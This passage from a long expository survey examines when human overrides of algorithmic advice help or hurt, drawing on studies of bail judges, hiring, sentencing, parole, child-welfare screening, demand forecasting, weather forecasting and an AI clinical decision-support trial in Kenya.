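The judges released 31,350 people, nearly as many as the 31,992 the algorithm would have released. They detained 3,784 people whom the algorithm considered safe and released 3,142 whom it considered dangerous. Of those 3,142, 29% committed misconduct. For the judges to match the algorithm, about 27% of the 3,784 people they detained would have had to commit misconduct if released, nearly twice the rate among the other defendants whom the algorithm considered safe.

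The researchers' extrapolation implies a misconduct rate of only about 9% for these 3,784 people. That seems too low, because they had an average of 13 earlier arrests, compared with seven for the low-scoring defendants whom judges released, and 52% were on parole or probation, compared with 18%. If they had behaved like the released defendants, the overrides would have added about 1.5 points of misconduct instead of 2.4. If 20% had committed misconduct, the overrides would have added about 0.8 points. These figures are rough because they leave out the researchers' adjustment for shifts. They suggest that the overrides did harm on average, but perhaps less than the headline figure indicates.

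Most of the harm came from judges detaining people the algorithm advised releasing. If those people would have behaved like other low-scoring defendants, about 86% of these overrides were wrong. In 71% of the cases where judges released someone against advice, the person committed no misconduct, so judging by the outcome, the override was right. If jailing a harmless person is as bad as releasing someone who goes on to miss court, judges should have followed the advice to release much more often, but they were usually right to reject the advice to detain.

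### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The extrapolation is least reliable for defendants whom most judges detain. A straight line also misleads if strict judges predict less well than lenient ones, because the strict judges' high misconduct rates then tilt the line and make the estimate at a 100% release rate too low. Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which makes this less likely. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, and then assumed first the best case and then the worst case for the algorithm, between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

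They also reran the analysis with other methods and other definitions of misconduct:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
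| Arrests for violent crime only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| White defendants only | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants only | 80% | 44% |

The comparison with the algorithm barely changes, but the comparison with random release ranges from 20% to 92%. Random release would produce the average misconduct rate of all defendants, which the researchers estimate at 14.7% with a standard error of one point. The judges' average was 15.9%, so a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change whether many judges did better or worse than random release. The claim that most judges would have done better by releasing defendants at random is therefore much weaker than the claim that most would have done better by following the algorithm.

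Based on the same estimate, the researchers say the court could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it does now. They value the extra earnings and benefits from releasing about 1,950 more people a year at $58 million. The claim about misconduct requires that only about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, although more than two in five of them had the highest score. Among people with that score whom judges did release, 29% committed misconduct. Even on the researchers' figures, releasing everyone would lower the rate of misconduct but add roughly 170 people a year to the number who commit it.

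The study also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. A judge who cares more about violence than about missed court dates might score poorly on the combined measure, but the table shows that judges did no better when the researchers counted only violent arrests. Judges might also accept more misconduct in return for equal treatment. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, but the fairer judges also tended to be more accurate.

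Some critics reject the standard used to judge these decisions. In Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*, O'Neil calls whom to jail before trial a philosophical and political question, and argues that it is hard to write an algorithm for something on which people have reached no consensus. Judges may also fear blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were more likely to follow advice to detain.

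Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges were pursuing unlawful aims by analysing defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards one of these groups therefore can't explain the result, but mercy towards individuals for unrecorded reasons still could. Such mercy was probably rare, because judges usually decided from the file before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. These conditions also gave judges little chance to gather private information, so judges who question defendants at length might override more successfully.

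In 31% of the cases where a judge detained someone against the algorithm's advice, a pretrial officer had recommended departing from it, so the override was not purely the judge's own. The researchers also count a defendant as detained if the judge set bail and the person couldn't pay, even if the judge expected them to pay.

### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group includes some judges who may well have done worse. The better group handled 21% of the cases. Under these judges, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and under the other judges it was 3.5 points higher.

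Luck must have helped put some judges in the better group, but it does not explain the whole gap. The researchers estimated each judge's performance from the first half of their cases and checked it against the second half. A judge predicted to have one point more misconduct than the algorithm went on to have 0.69 points more.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendant. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this could be a chance result, because the standard error was 12 points and this was the only one of eight characteristics with a clear relationship.

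The researchers then built a separate model for each group that imitated its decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as experts usually did in older studies of prediction. The better judges outperformed their model, so they seem to have found real exceptions of the kind Meehl illustrated with the broken leg.

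The better and weaker judges had the same files. For defendants with the same score and similar records, the weaker judges were 9.1 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3.3 points for the better judges, although the address did little to predict misconduct. The better judges gave more weight to a violent charge involving an adult, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and the ability to pay.

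Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.064). Misconduct did not fall detectably, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

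The better judges also set money bail less often, and they required drug or alcohol treatment 9.3 percentage points more often and supervision 12.8 percentage points more often. This complicates the claim that they were better at prediction. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, these judges may have released the same sort of people as their colleagues and managed them better afterwards. The method can't separate the two explanations because it assumes that release conditions don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct.

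On these estimates, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would cut misconduct by 2.4 points, and requiring only the weaker judges to follow it would cut misconduct by about 2.8. Letting the better judges override the algorithm would therefore reduce misconduct by only about 0.4 points more, and the court would first have to identify those judges from noisy records. Giving all judges better information about which facts predict misconduct might be more practical, and the researchers suggest regular feedback of this kind.

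### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Employers face the selective outcomes problem too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, such as data entry and call-centre jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. According to an earlier version of the paper, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and workers hired with its help stayed about 15% longer.

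The researchers reasoned that managers might overrule the test often because they had good private information, in which case they would hire better workers, or because they had poor judgement, in which case they would hire worse ones. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. The researchers concluded that many managers were biased or mistaken.

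The hiring evidence is weaker than the bail evidence. The timing of the test's arrival gives a fairly clean estimate of its benefit, but managers were not randomly assigned to applicants. Where the work is unpleasant, for example, a manager might lose staff quickly and also hire more yellow applicants because green ones turned the job down. Comparing similar pools of applicants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Length of stay is also only part of what an employer wants, although it matters a great deal in jobs with high turnover.

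Managers who overruled the hiring test more often had worse results, but the bail study found no clear relationship between judges' override rates and their accuracy. Override rates might therefore help an institution identify some poor hiring managers, but they would be little help in identifying poor judges.

### Virginia judges and a sentencing score

In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk score to help sentencing judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from its advice. There was no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. In the 2019 version, they reported that offenders with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but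 that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi estimated the effect of these departures by simulating a court that always followed the recommendations. They report that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges tended to imprison the more dangerous people at each score, the true rise in reoffending would be larger.

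Even if the simulation is right, it doesn't settle whether the judges' overrides were a loss. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, and by that standard the state lost part of the intended benefit. A judge who cared most about preventing crime could defend the overrides by citing the slightly lower reoffending. In the loss formula, the answer depends on *m* and *f*, and the two sides disagree about their size.

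The omitted payoff problem also arises here because these judges were passing sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures from the advice. Risk scores usually count youth against an offender, for example, while many judges see it as a reason for mercy. But the departures also brought longer sentences for Black defendants, which mercy can't excuse.

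### Parole officers who tightened supervision

Unlike bail judges, parole officers decide how closely to watch people who are already free. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Officers could choose a different level. The researchers analysed 8,352 people whose scores were next to one of the two cutoffs, since people on either side of a cutoff should be much alike.

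| Officer's decision | Parolees | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose tighter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose looser supervision | 941 | 63% |

After adjustment, tighter supervision was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, and looser supervision made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, these results mean that the officers' overrides reduced crime when they tightened supervision and saved staff time without increasing crime when they loosened it.

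The design supports this reading less firmly than the bail study's design supports its own conclusion. Assamidanov and Powell describe officers as randomly assigned, but their main comparison is between parolees whose officers overrode the algorithm and those whose officers did not. Officers chose whom to override, so the comparison still has the confounding that random assignment was meant to remove. The boundaries help only by making the parolees' scores similar.

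The researchers argue that any bias works against their finding, because officers would tighten supervision for the people they considered most dangerous. But their data suggest that the tightened group was less likely to be arrested again to begin with. Parolees under tightened supervision had more violent convictions on average, but fewer earlier arrests for drug and property offences, and the estimated benefit fell from 8.0 points to 6.0 when the researchers added criminal history to the analysis. Unrecorded differences could account for more of the benefit.

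Lower rearrest would also not by itself show that the officers knew something the algorithm did not. If closer supervision prevents crime among parolees in general, officers who add more of it will get better results whether or not they choose the right people. A study would have to find that closer supervision helped the people they picked more than it would have helped others with the same score. In a 2026 review of research on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

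### Overrides before the score reaches the judge

All these studies treat the score as the algorithm's own output, but officials can change it first. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who worked in or around pretrial systems, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, fill in the score and may formally override its recommendation if they explain why in writing. Many told Riley that they also influenced the score informally by how they recorded the facts.

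The state's rules count a defendant as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer counted work whether or not it was on the books and taxed, because he cared whether the person had a structured use of their time. That may well be a better measure of stability than a payslip, but it means two officers can give the same person different scores. If an officer lowers a score and the judge then follows the recommendation, the court's data show no override, although a human judgement has replaced the algorithm's.

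The interviews show why a low override rate is poor evidence that people are following the algorithm, and why strict rules for judges might move discretion to an earlier stage that researchers can't see. They can't show how often people use discretion at that stage or whether it makes the scores less accurate.

### Child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

The bail study measures overrides of an algorithm that was working as designed. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a tool that sometimes displayed the wrong score because of a technical fault. The tool shows staff on a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score for each report as they decide which reports the county should investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's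 approval. Riley, summarising earlier research, adds that overrides by child-welfare caseworkers may also reduce racial disparities.

The fault is useful for research because nobody chose which families it affected and the researchers could work out the correct scores afterwards. This let them identify wrong advice without waiting to see whether a child came to harm. But a correct score is only a better estimate of the risk, so the study shows that staff noticed faulty advice, not that their decisions protected more children.

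The hotline workers also had an advantage over the bail judges. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score did not fit the facts. When a score is calculated correctly, a judge has no such discrepancy to notice and can improve on the score only by knowing something about the defendant that it leaves out. An institution that trained its staff to accept every score would avoid some of the bail judges' mistakes, but it would also lose the hotline workers' ability to notice when the tool was producing wrong scores.

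## Forecast archives: planners and weather forecasters who change a model's forecast

Researchers who study forecasts can usually compare both the model's forecast and the changed one with what happened, whereas the bail researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. For example, a company's software predicts next month's sales of a shampoo, a planner raises the figure, and the company later counts what it sold. If the company kept both forecasts, a researcher can calculate how much more or less accurate the change made the forecast. Confounding is also a smaller problem. Planners choose which forecasts to change, but both forecasts are for the same product in the same month, so anything unusual about that product affects both.

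Forecast records are easiest to judge when the forecast can't influence the outcome, as with tomorrow's rain. A sales forecast sometimes affects sales. If a company forecasts sales of 600 units, stocks that many, and customers want 650, it sells 600 and the forecast looks perfect. Some records are also incomplete. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied a drug company that adjusted its sales history for months when it had run out of stock, but had not kept the software's original forecasts, so the researchers had to recreate them with a similar program.

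### What one change can gain or lose

A planner who changes a number can override the software a little or a lot, unlike a judge who must either release or detain. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of software that forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner who raises the forecast to 650, and actual sales of 580. The software was wrong by 20 units and the planner by 70, so the change added 50 units of error. If *S* is the software's forecast, *F* the planner's final forecast and *A* actual sales, then:

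**Change in error = |*F* − *A*| − |*S* − *A*|**

A positive result means the planner made the forecast worse. The same change from 600 to 650 would have had different effects at other levels of sales:

| Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | 50 worse |
| 610 | 10 | 40 | 30 worse |
| 625 | 25 | 25 | None |
| 640 | 40 | 10 | 30 better |
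| 700 | 100 | 50 | 50 better |

The change makes the forecast more accurate only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If sales are 610, the planner was right that the software's forecast was too low, but raised it too far. A change also can't reduce or increase the error by more than its own size, so a small change can do little good or harm.

To compare products that sell in very different quantities, researchers usually divide each error by actual sales. With sales of 580, the software's error is 3.4% and the planner's is 12.1%. Over many forecasts, a few huge errors can strongly affect the mean of these percentages, while the median describes a typical forecast.

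Percentage errors penalise forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low, which matters when comparing planners' upward and downward changes. If a planner doubles a correct forecast of 100, the error is 100%, but if a planner halves a correct forecast of 200, the error is 50%.

### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. At the three manufacturers, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

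*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, analysed 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 products, made one month ahead at the manufacturers and one week ahead at the retailer. Planners changed about 70% of the manufacturers' forecasts and about 10% of the retailer's. The means below exclude the most extreme errors.

| Forecasts | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, after change | Median error, software | Median error, after change |
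|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The mean error fell by 20.3 percentage points when the manufacturers' planners lowered a forecast and grew by 10.5 points when they raised one. Across all 7,405 changes, the mean error fell by 3.6 points, the same overall improvement that Fildes and Goodwin reported in 2007.

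The median error of raised forecasts fell slightly, but a minority overshot so far that the mean error rose. The damage came mainly from the 34% of upward changes that went in the wrong direction, which added 44 points of error on average. Upward changes look worse than downward ones partly because percentage errors penalise high forecasts more heavily. But planners also misjudged the direction more often when they raised a forecast than when they lowered one (34% against 28%), and that difference doesn't depend on the error measure.

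The size of a change gives some indication of how much the planner knew. Fildes and colleagues split the manufacturers' changes at the median size. Among upward changes, 55% of the smaller ones and 74% of the larger ones went in the right direction. For downward changes the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make a large change only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small changes looked more like a way of showing that the planner was doing something. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on than of those they see later.

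The researchers attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They also considered whether planners had expected the right change in the wrong month, for example by expecting a promotion to take effect too soon. If so, a wrong upward change should usually have come just before a right one. But when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast again after a change in the wrong direction, 43% of these increases were wrong too.

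If the manufacturers had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the mean error across all the forecasts that planners changed would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 3.6. This average includes the forecasts that planners raised, which would have reverted to the software's figure. Fildes and Goodwin claimed a cut of over 20 points, but that applies only to the forecasts that planners lowered. A ban would also have blocked the upward changes that helped.

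### What the retailer's planners were trying to forecast

The upward changes made by the retailer's planners doubled the mean error, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners often wanted a figure that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out, rather than a prediction of the most likely level of sales. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the busiest weeks.

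The omitted payoff problem arises in shops as well as courtrooms, so counting each of those increases as an error misrepresents what the planner was doing. But Fildes and Goodwin still criticized the practice. The planners called the higher number a forecast, so other managers could mistake it for expected sales. Nobody had worked out what chance of running out was acceptable, or checked whether the changes led to too much stock.

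How much planners' changes help also depends on how good the software is. Fildes and colleagues compared the software with a "naive" forecast, which assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last one's. At the retailer, the naive forecast had a lower mean error than the software in every group. For the forecasts that planners lowered, the mean error was 40.9% for the software, 28.5% after the planners' changes and 24.5% for the naive forecast. The planners improved on poor software, but they would have done better still by copying last week's sales, so the gain is weak evidence of skill.

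The planners' skill looks more genuine at the manufacturers. When they lowered a forecast, their mean error was 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for the naive forecast. But some of their gain came from correcting software that the companies had set up badly. Forecasters sometimes gave the software only six months of sales history, which left it little chance of finding seasonal patterns.

### Later archives: about half the changes help

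The drug company that Fildes and Goodwin followed for fifteen years was one of the original four companies, so their 2021 study isn't independent evidence, but it shows the process in detail. The software's forecast went through two rounds of changes. First, a manager replaced the software's trend line with one that looked right, sometimes by dragging it across the graph with a mouse. This took effort but barely improved accuracy, with a median error of 14.5% for the managers' version and 14.8% for the recreated software forecasts. Then a committee met to adjust the figure for market news, such as a competitor's plans. The company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

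The committees changed 62.3% of the forecasts and improved 51.3% of those they changed. The median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. Fildes and Goodwin also compared the average error before and after the change for each product, which avoids the bias of percentage errors against high forecasts. By this measure, downward changes reduced error by 20% and upward changes increased it by 11%, so the difference between the two directions does not depend on the earlier error measure. Downward changes of less than 10% reduced error by 3.4%, compared with 25% for those between 10% and 50%.

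Results from other archives are similar. Fildes and Goodwin report that Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee (2009) found that 53.5% of the adjusted forecasts they analysed were worse than the statistical model's. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of facts the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to cues that were irrelevant or poor predictors of future sales.

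In these archives, *p*, the share of overrides in which the advice was right, is close to one half, so the net result depends on whether the helpful changes are larger than the harmful ones. The manufacturers' planners could therefore reduce the mean error while making many forecasts worse.

Most of this evidence concerns forecasts from simple statistical software that extends past sales into the future, so a planner who knows about next month's promotion has an advantage over it. Newer systems already take account of promotions, prices and weather. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, examined 30 million AI forecasts from 2019 at a large European retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners changed about 5% of them, and on average their changes did not improve accuracy.

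*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an article from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that only half of the planners' changes to the forecast helped. Planners tended to adjust for a discount or the weather when the AI had already done so, counting the same fact twice. But when they knew something the AI couldn't, such as a local event or a competitor's move, the chance that a change helped rose above 70%. Again, large increases were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and more accurate.

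At this retailer, the main loss from the overrides seems to have been staff time. The planners left 95% of the forecasts alone, which limited the possible harm. The figures come from one company in one year, and accuracy differs from profit because running out of fresh bread and throwing it away cost a shop different amounts.

### Experiments that measured profit

Two experiments at sellers of car parts measured the financial effect of overrides. In one, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), a retailer's software flagged products that particular stores should stop stocking. Merchants, the employees who decide what the stores carry, could overrule it and keep a product. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the other 85%. Because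 the stores were chosen at random, a difference in profit between the two groups measures the effect of the merchants' power to override.

The merchants' overrides reduced the profitability of the products in the experiment by 5.77%. They lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

This makes sense if the software judged a product by its past sales. A part for a recent car model has sold little so far, but demand will rise as those cars age and need repairs. A merchant who knows the car market can predict this rise, which past sales don't show. For an old part, the sales history contains most of the relevant information, so a merchant who keeps the part in stock may be hoping for sales that won't return.

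In the researchers' checks, the merchants' advantage over the software on a growing product in a given store was roughly three times as large as their disadvantage on a mature or declining one. They did worse overall because growing products were far less common. In several checks, the average gain from following the software was only just distinguishable from chance, while the gains and losses for each type of product were clear. Letting merchants override the software only for growing products would probably have earned more than giving them either full discretion or none.

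The second experiment had the opposite result on average. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the sales forecast that an algorithm used to work out how much to stock. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the process to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so the gain is very unlikely to have come from those alone.

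The two results are compatible because the merchants did different jobs. In the first experiment, they rejected the software's final decision. In the second, they supplied information and left the calculation to the software. Older comparisons of experts with formulas found that people collect information better than they combine it, and the second experiment used the merchants for the task people do better. But comparing the two experiments doesn't cleanly test that idea, because they also differed in their software and in the decision being made.

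*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* also confirms that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. This weakens any conclusion based on accuracy alone, whether it favours the planners or the software. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied pricing in two field experiments at Zalando, a European online shop where algorithms price most products and managers can overrule them. They found that the managers' overrides can reduce profits.

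### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have worked from computer models for decades, and public agencies publish detailed scores of forecast accuracy. The models simulate the atmosphere from measurements of its current state. Forecasters compare the models' results, look at newer satellite and radar images, and issue a forecast that may differ from every model's.

In 2014 David Novak and colleagues compared forecasts from the Weather Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, with the models its staff had available. In predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day, the forecasters beat the two main American models by 20% to 40% over two decades, and the leading European model by 5% to 15%. They also improved on temperature forecasts that a statistical method had already corrected for the model's usual errors. As with sales planners, their large changes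 helped most, and those of at least 8°F generally brought large gains.

But the forecasters did not beat the best automatic method, which combined many model runs and corrected them for known biases. Part of their skill was doing by hand what this method did by computer. Their overrides improved a lot on a single model's forecast but had no detectable advantage over the best automatic forecast available at about the same time. Whether the forecasters seem worth employing can therefore depend on which aid the researcher compares them with.

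After every season, the National Hurricane Center publishes a similar comparison of its official forecasts of each storm's path and strength with the models' forecasts. The official path forecasts have been much more accurate than any single model, but usually only about as accurate as a "consensus", a simple or weighted average of several good models, and sometimes slightly worse.

The comparison changed in 2025 with AI models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere and produce a forecast in minutes. In a preliminary analysis of the 2025 Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm paths better than both the physics-based models and the official forecasts. Five days ahead, its average error was about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American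 global model.

The official forecasters could see Google's predictions and would have done better that season by adopting them outright. But they couldn't have known this beforehand, since the model was new, and a season of 13 named storms is a small sample. The centre also tries not to move its predicted path back and forth every six hours, because officials use it to plan evacuations. A forecaster may therefore change the path gradually when the newest evidence supports a sudden change, accepting some extra error to give people a forecast they can act on.

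A forecaster can use a model's advice without fully accepting it, as happened with Hurricane Melissa. In October 2025, while Melissa was still a tropical storm, the forecaster on duty noted that roughly 40 of the 50 runs of Google's model showed it becoming a category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. The forecaster predicted very rapid strengthening to category 4 but was not ready to predict category 5. Melissa reached category 5 and struck Jamaica at that strength. The forecast was still bold, and a single storm can't show whether such caution improves forecasts on average.

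### Forecasts of world events

There is no long sales history or set of equations for forecasting whether a government will fall by June. In 2018, the US intelligence agencies' research arm began running the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which gave volunteers machine forecasts to help them answer questions about world events. Andrés Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) analysed how forecasters in such a system used the machine's numbers. They used forecasts that people had made without a model to estimate what each person would otherwise have believed, then calculated how far the machine's forecasts moved them.

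Forecasters rarely relied on the model. When they did use one, they tended to pick a model that agreed with what they already thought. Only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models could be expected to do well. Most people were losing some accuracy, but urging everyone to follow the models would not have taught them to judge when to use one, as the better forecasters did. The estimate also depends on how well forecasts made without a model represent the beliefs of people who saw one.

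Those machines were mostly statistical models that extrapolated from past data. Language models can read the news and explain their reasoning, which may make their advice easier to use. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people one of two assistants built on a language model. One followed the habits of good forecasters, and the other was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often such events usually happen). Among 991 participants answering six questions, both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group, which used a weaker assistant that gave no numerical predictions.

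The surprising result for the overconfident assistant makes the experiment hard to interpret. If badly designed advice helped as much as good advice, people may have gained more from the facts and arguments in the conversation than from the number. The experiment also used only six questions, and one unusual question affected the results considerably.

ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores language models against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. While a model is less accurate than an expert forecaster, the expert loses little by usually overriding it. Once they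 are equally accurate, the average of their probabilities will usually be more accurate than either one alone.

### When a person's change helps

Whether a change improves a forecast depends mostly on whether the person has relevant information that the model lacks. A planner may have heard about a street festival, or a merchant may understand the market for a new car part. A planner who lowers a forecast because rain is coming has no such information if the software has already allowed for the rain. McKinley, Brau and colleagues say that planners should intervene only when they know of a special event such as a supplier's strike. Their advice is sensible, but it requires planners to know what the software has already taken into account, and many don't. One forecaster at the drug company admitted not knowing how the system calculated its figures.

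*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which people added most to AI forecasts when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and least when it looked a short way ahead and uncertainty was high. Over a long horizon, a person may know of plans that have not yet affected sales. In a noisy market, most short-term movements are random, and a planner who finds a reason for each one will adjust the forecast for changes that don't last.

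Weather forecasters improve on models' forecasts of the next day's rain, so a short horizon doesn't itself prevent people from adding value. These forecasters have satellite and radar images that are newer than the model's starting data, whereas a planner looking at last week's sales usually has no information that the software lacks.

Feedback probably helps too, if somebody looks at it. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and their agency scores their forecasts. Sales planners also learn the outcome within weeks, but in a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, only 44% of company forecasters said they checked whether their changes had improved accuracy. Planners who remember their successful changes and never count the others can't find out that half of their changes made the forecast worse.

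*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) covers about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, but they reacted more strongly to errors from the AI than to similar errors from a traditional model. Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion examine this pattern more closely.

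A company can also recover some of the loss by correcting planners' changes automatically. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing the usual bias from adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. As a simple illustration, if a planner's increases have typically been twice as large as they should have been, the software can halve the next one. When the planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650, the software changes it to 625. If the company then sells 610 units, the error is 15 instead of 40. The planner can still report that demand is rising, and nobody has to persuade them to trust the software.

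## Randomised trials of advice in clinics, emergency calls and courts

Planners can compare two archived forecasts for the same month, but clinic records contain only the treatment that the patient received. Researchers can measure how advice affects patients by randomly assigning which clinicians receive it. Apart from chance differences, randomisation spreads busy shifts and difficult patients evenly between the groups. This avoids the problem in the TREWS study of sepsis alerts, which could not separate the effect of prompt confirmation from that of better staffing.

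The clinicians in such a trial remain free to reject the advice, as they would be in ordinary work. The trial measures what an institution gains by providing the advice, overrides included. If the advice changes a share *s* of decisions, and each changed decision improves the outcome by *b* on average, then:

**Effect of providing advice = *sb***

If a warning changes 5 treatment decisions in every 100, and each change lowers the patient's risk of a complication by 10 percentage points, the complication rate falls by half a percentage point. A trial can find no effect because people override the advice, because they would have done the same thing without it, or because following it does not help.

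To directly measure the loss from overriding, researchers need another group in which everyone has to follow the advice. A retailer can require this in a random 15% of its stores, but a hospital can rarely require it of its doctors. Medical researchers therefore have to combine the trial's result with a review of the rejected advice.

### AI Consult and the alerts "left in red"

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. In 2025 it introduced AI Consult, which sends the notes of a visit to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, each time the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up but can leave the decision unchanged.

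Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran the model and stored its answers without showing them to the clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

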